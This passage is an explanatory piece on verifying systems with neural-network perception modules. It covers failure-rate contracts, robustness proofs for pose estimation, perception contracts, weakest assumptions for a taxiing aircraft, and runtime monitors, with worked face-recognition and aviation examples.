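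*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies the rule to a car that has to stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract requires the brakes and the vehicle to stop in time whenever their input is "red". The other requires the network that classifies the camera image to output "red" for a red light. Checking the whole car at once would mean combining every state of the brakes with every possible image, and there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000×600 pixels.

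### Adding up the failures

No face network is right every time, so in practice the contracts need failure rates. Suppose that the pose error exceeds 5 degrees in at most 1% of cases. Suppose also that in at most 2% of cases the pose error stays within 5 degrees and identification still fails. Every failure falls into one of these two groups, so

P(failure) ≤ P(pose error > 5°) + P(pose error ≤ 5° and failure) ≤ 1% + 2% = 3%

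The 3% limit holds even if the two kinds of error are not independent, as when a dark photograph causes trouble for both networks. The true failure rate may be lower, because the identity network will sometimes succeed despite a bad angle. But the limits add up with more modules, so ten modules that each fail at most 1% of the time give a limit of 10%, even if they all fail on the same few photographs.

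The sum is valid only if both percentages apply to the images the system will receive. Suppose the engineer measured the 1% in a well-lit photo booth, but the system runs at a gate where a third of the photographs are taken after dark, when 10% of pose errors exceed 5 degrees. The rate at the gate is then 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 10% = 4%, and the limit for the whole system rises to at least 6%. Rowley's router had the same problem with scenery, which its separate test hadn't covered.

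The sum also fails if the engineer tests the identity network only on perfect angles, for instance from a measuring rig, because a 2% failure rate in that test applies only to a pose error of zero. Suppose the rate stays at 2% for pose errors below 3 degrees but rises to 8% for errors between 3 and 5 degrees, and half the photographs fall into each range. Identification then fails about 5% of the time when the pose contract holds, so the total could reach 6%, although both original measurements were correct.

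There are two better ways to test the second stage. One is to use the angles that the pose network actually produces. This gives an accurate figure, but only for that pose network. Since both networks have to run anyway, the engineer could instead measure how often the whole system fails.

The other way is to try a range of wrong angles for each photograph and count a failure if any of them causes a mistake. Trying errors of −5, 0 and +5 degrees in each of the three angles takes 27 runs per photograph and leaves the values in between untested. The failure rate will be higher, but if those untested values would cause no further failures, it applies to any pose network that meets the first contract. With three pose networks and four identity networks to choose from, the engineer needs seven sets of tests instead of twelve.

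### Promises about pose and promises about identity

Pose can be measured, so a pose contract can limit how far the output may be from the true value. But no formula over the pixels defines whether two photographs show the same person. Two photographs of Anna taken ten years apart may differ more than photographs of Anna and her sister. The right answer comes from a record of who was in front of the camera, so engineers check identity networks with tests on labelled photographs.

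What a proof can establish about an identity network is usually *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular image leave the answer unchanged. For an image x₀ and a limit ε, the property is

for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, the network gives the same answer for x as for x₀

where |x − x₀| might be the largest change in any one pixel. Suppose a face verifier uses the cosine score on embeddings of length 1 and accepts pairs that score above 0.5. If a tool proves that no allowed change moves an embedding by more than 0.15, the score can't change by more than 0.15 either. A pair that scores 0.70 will still match after any such change. A pair that scores 0.60 might fall to 0.45, so for that pair the proof doesn't settle the matter.

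A robust answer can still be wrong. A network that accepts every pair of faces as a match is perfectly robust. If a network confuses Anna with her sister, a proof of robustness only shows that it will still confuse them when the picture changes slightly.

A proof of local robustness usually covers only the inputs close to one example. Păsăreanu and colleagues extend it to larger regions by grouping training examples that are close together and have the same label, then trying to prove that every input in the region gets that label. They applied this method to networks that advise drones how to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Starting from about 2.7 million examples, they ruled out every wrong answer in 125 regions and specific wrong answers in another 52, but the proofs don't cover inputs outside those regions.

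Proofs about pose have a related problem. The angle of a head can be measured, but no formula over the pixels defines the set of all photographs of a face turned by less than 30 degrees, so nobody can give that set to a verification tool. Researchers have either started from real photographs and proved results for altered versions of them, or written a formula for the picture itself.

### Altered photographs of an aircraft

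Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, started from photographs of an aircraft parked at an airport. Their system has two stages with a measurable interface. A CNN locates 23 chosen points of the aircraft in the picture, and an ordinary geometric calculation then finds the pose, because the positions of these points on the real aircraft are known. The basic requirement allowed an error of 10 degrees in each angle and of 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. They verified it as follows:

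1. They calculated how far each point could be from its true place in the picture before the pose error became too large.
2. They made up to four altered versions of each photograph by pasting in people or vehicles. The proof had to cover every blend of these versions with the original.
3. A verification tool worked through the CNN layer by layer and calculated a set that contains every output the CNN could produce for those blends. If the whole set lay within the limits from the first step, the tool had proved the property.

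The set in the third step is usually larger than the true set of outputs, because an exact calculation would take too long. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the network makes mistakes. The blends are also a limited kind of change. The blend halfway between the original picture and a version with a truck shows a half-transparent truck, and the proof doesn't cover a truck parked anywhere else.

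The CNN had about 657,000 parameters and took 64×64-pixel images. With four altered versions and all the objects beside the aircraft, the tool proved the property for 55.3% of the photographs, taking 73 seconds each on average. With a tolerance of 15 degrees and correspondingly larger position errors, it proved the property for 85.5%, in 23 seconds each. These percentages exclude photographs whose pose error was already too large before any alteration. The researchers also covered uniform changes in brightness, but only up to 2 levels out of 255.

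They then verified a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters on images of 256×256 pixels. They describe the network as roughly ten times larger than those in existing work. The tolerance was 15 degrees, and each alteration was a 3×3-pixel square. When the squares missed the aircraft, the tool proved the property for 93.5% of the photographs, in 314 seconds on average. When the squares covered some of the 23 points, it proved the property for 94.0% but took 1,572 seconds (about 26 minutes) per photograph, on a server with 48 processor cores and four graphics processors.

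The first step is the weakest, because the researchers tested the connection between point errors and pose errors instead of proving it. With a 10-degree tolerance, the pose stayed acceptable in about 99.9% of samples when they moved the points to the edges of their limits. The limits were also extremely conservative, since only about 3 in 100,000 acceptable pose errors kept every point within its limits.

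Much of this caution comes from giving each point its own limit. Suppose a calculation requires the distance between two points to be accurate to within 4 pixels. Limiting each point's error to 2 pixels guarantees this. But if both points shift by 3 pixels in the same direction, both errors exceed the limit even though the distance is still exactly right.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses joint limits instead. The paper's tool searches the set of possible outputs for a combination of point errors that breaks the joint condition. If there is none, the tool has proved the property. The table gives results, in percentages, for the smaller CNN with four altered versions of each photograph. "Passed" means that 100 randomly chosen blends all met the limits. The allowed position error shrinks in proportion to the angle.

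| Allowed angle error | Beside aircraft: passed | Beside: joint proof | Beside: separate proofs | Over aircraft: passed | Over: joint proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100 | 97.0 | 53.0 | 100 | 51.6 |
| 5° | 100 | 98.0 | 0 | 100 | 46.8 |
| 2° | 99.5 | 62.1 | 0 | 89.0 | 20.9 |
| 1° | 90.7 | 7.2 | 0 | 67.9 | 1.9 |

The true share of robust photographs lies between the share proved robust and the share that passed the tests. These differ by only two percentage points at 5 degrees with objects beside the aircraft, but at 1 degree the true share could be anywhere from 7.2% to 90.7%. The proofs also work much less well when an object covers part of the aircraft, and the corresponding cases for a face, such as glasses or a hand over the mouth, matter most. Even a successful proof covers only the points in the picture, and getting from those points to the pose still relies on an approximation.

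These results don't give a single limit on network size. On the same network, the joint method took 19 to 37 seconds per photograph when objects were beside the aircraft and 141 to 253 seconds when they covered part of it. The ResNet was about 18 times larger, but the researchers verified it only with a loose tolerance and tiny alterations, so its results don't show that a 5-degree contract would be practical at that size.

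### A formula for the picture

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) verified a network that controls a landing aircraft from pictures of the runway. They reduced the runway to two lines and the picture to 16×16 black-and-white pixels. The aircraft's position and pitch then determine exactly which pixels the lines cross.

They wrote this calculation as a second neural network, with weights set by hand, and joined it to the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and pitch as input and returns a control action, so ordinary verification tools can check it without any photographs. The part that draws the lines needs 68 units per pixel for each line, or 34,816 in all, while the controller has only two layers of 128 units.

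The researchers divided the possible positions and pitches into 4,096 small regions. They first calculated how much the control action could vary within a region without the aircraft reaching a specified unsafe state. This took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each amount of variation they tried. A verification tool then checked that the network stayed within the largest acceptable amount. This check took 76 seconds per region on average, so checking all 4,096 on one machine would take about three and a half days. The researchers report that the network satisfied the safety requirement.

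This proof covers every position within a region, including positions nobody photographed. It assumes a very simple world, where the camera has no noise and the aircraft flies at constant speed, always pointing towards the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also say that the number of pixels directly affects how far the method can scale.

No comparable formula exists for faces. A designer could try to prove a pose contract for every face that a computer model of heads can render, but someone would still have to show that real photographs are close enough to the rendered images for the proof to apply.

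### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois proves more about the system around the network than about the network itself. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied an automatic landing system and a racing drone that flies through gates. They describe the image processing in both as well beyond what verification tools can handle.

Their *perception contract* M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

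- *Conformance*: in every environment that the contract covers, the estimate falls within M(x).
- *Correctness*: the system stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) it receives.

For head pose, M(x) could allow an error of 3 degrees for frontal faces and 12 degrees for near-profiles. Allowing larger errors makes the contract easier for the pose network to meet, but the rest of the system must then work correctly despite those errors, which is harder.

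Li and colleagues prove correctness from the equations of motion and estimate conformance from samples. If a share p̂ of n samples falls within the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the pose error exceeds 5 degrees in 0.5% of the test photographs. To conclude with 99% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, as the pose contract states, the engineer needs about 92,000 photographs under one formula and about 3,000 under another designed for rare failures. Both formulas assume that the photographs come from the population the system will meet and that the engineer fixed the contract before drawing them. The algorithm that Li and colleagues give violates the second assumption because it fits the contract to the same samples it counts.

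If the contract is too wide to prove the system safe, another algorithm narrows the range of environments until either the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a case that fails. The researchers found conditions under which they could prove each system safe, and they also identified a low sun as a possible danger. The proofs depend on conformance to the contract, which the researchers checked only on samples.

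A small failure rate per image can also become a large one over a sequence. If 99% of images conform and failures are independent, all 100 images in a sequence will conform only 37% of the time.

### Working backwards from the rest of the system

In the face example, the engineer picked the 5-degree limit. It would be better to calculate the limit from what the rest of the system needs. Suppose a gate accepts a photograph when the estimated yaw is at most 30 degrees, and it must never accept a head turned by more than 35. Keeping the pose error within 5 degrees is enough to ensure this, but so is a weaker requirement, that the estimate be above 30 whenever the true yaw is above 35. An estimate of 20 for a head that faces straight ahead breaks the 5-degree limit but doesn't make the gate decide wrongly.

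The least demanding condition that still guarantees the property is called the *weakest assumption*. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates it for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

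The researchers left TaxiNet out of the analysis. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, allowed the estimates to take any value, and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates could lead there. The weakest assumption rules out those estimates and allows all others.

With nine possible estimates, the calculation took 0.08 seconds on a laptop and the assumption had 7 states. With 303 possible estimates, it took 82 seconds and the assumption had 301 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709. The calculation didn't involve TaxiNet, so the network's size made no difference.

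The resulting requirements can be less strict than requiring every estimate to be correct. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side of the line and is pointing away from it at an angle of about 12 to 35 degrees. Three of the nine estimates are safe, and all three make the controller turn the aircraft back towards the line. One is correct, one wrongly puts the aircraft near the centre line, and one wrongly gives its heading as roughly straight.

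The other half of the rule requires proving that TaxiNet and its camera satisfy the assumption, which was infeasible. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the requirements to test and train the network, and monitoring its output during operation.

The method would help less with a face system. It works because the controller is ordinary software with a manageable number of states. A gate with a fixed limit on yaw is just as easy to analyse, but an identity network is as hard to analyse as the pose network that feeds it. Finding the weakest assumption would require knowing, for every photograph, which wrong angles the identity network can tolerate.

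### What can void a contract

Verifying modules separately provides a guarantee for the whole system only if each module's output is guaranteed to be accurate enough for the module that uses it. If the pose network guarantees its angles to within 15 degrees and the identity network needs them to within 5, both networks can meet their contracts and the combined system still has no guarantee. If the pose network passes on an embedding instead of angles, there is no measured true value to set a tolerance around.

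Signals hidden in a module's output can also undermine the combined claim, even when the output meets its contract. Suppose the pose network reads 4 degrees too high whenever someone wears glasses, and the identity network has learned to use this error. Both networks pass their tests. Then an engineer installs a more accurate pose network, much as Qi and colleagues replaced faulty class modules, and identification gets worse for people with glasses. The 2% figure no longer applies if the engineer measured it with the old network's angles, but it still holds if it came from trying every error up to 5 degrees, because that range includes the new network's angles.

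Retraining both networks together can void both contracts, because the numbers passed between them may no longer represent angles. The simplest protection is to freeze each module's weights once it has passed its tests. An engineer who later replaces one module then has to check only the new one, provided that the other's contract covers every input the new module may send. Frozen modules still need new tests if the photographs change, for example when a new camera is installed at the gate.

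*Runtime monitors* catch some of what checks before deployment miss. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that these checks are often not enough for systems that rely on learned perception. A monitor checks the system while it runs and triggers a safe response when it detects a possible problem. It usually can't compare an estimate with the true value, because a system that had the true value wouldn't need the network.

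The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for TaxiNet therefore uses only the estimates, and intervenes when their sequence could lead to an unsafe state. In their model, the monitored aircraft always stayed safe, but the chance of an intervention approached 100% the longer it taxied, for both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network. When a monitor intervenes at a border gate, the gate can take another photograph or call an officer, but an aircraft needs a fallback that is safe while it is moving.

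Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract to correct the estimates during operation. They reverse the contract, so that for an estimate y it gives every true state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

If a pose contract permits an error of up to 5 degrees, an estimated yaw of 28 degrees means that the true yaw is between 23 and 33 degrees. A cautious gate with a limit of 30 degrees would require another photograph, because the true yaw could be as high as 33.

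Miao and colleagues applied the same idea to simulated cars that use cameras to stay in lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. They took 45 scenarios in which perception errors had led to a safety violation, and made the controller act on the riskiest state consistent with each estimate. This prevented the violation in 33 of them, or 73%, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They think the other 12 may have failed because the reversed contract, which they had learned from data, didn't always include the car's true state.
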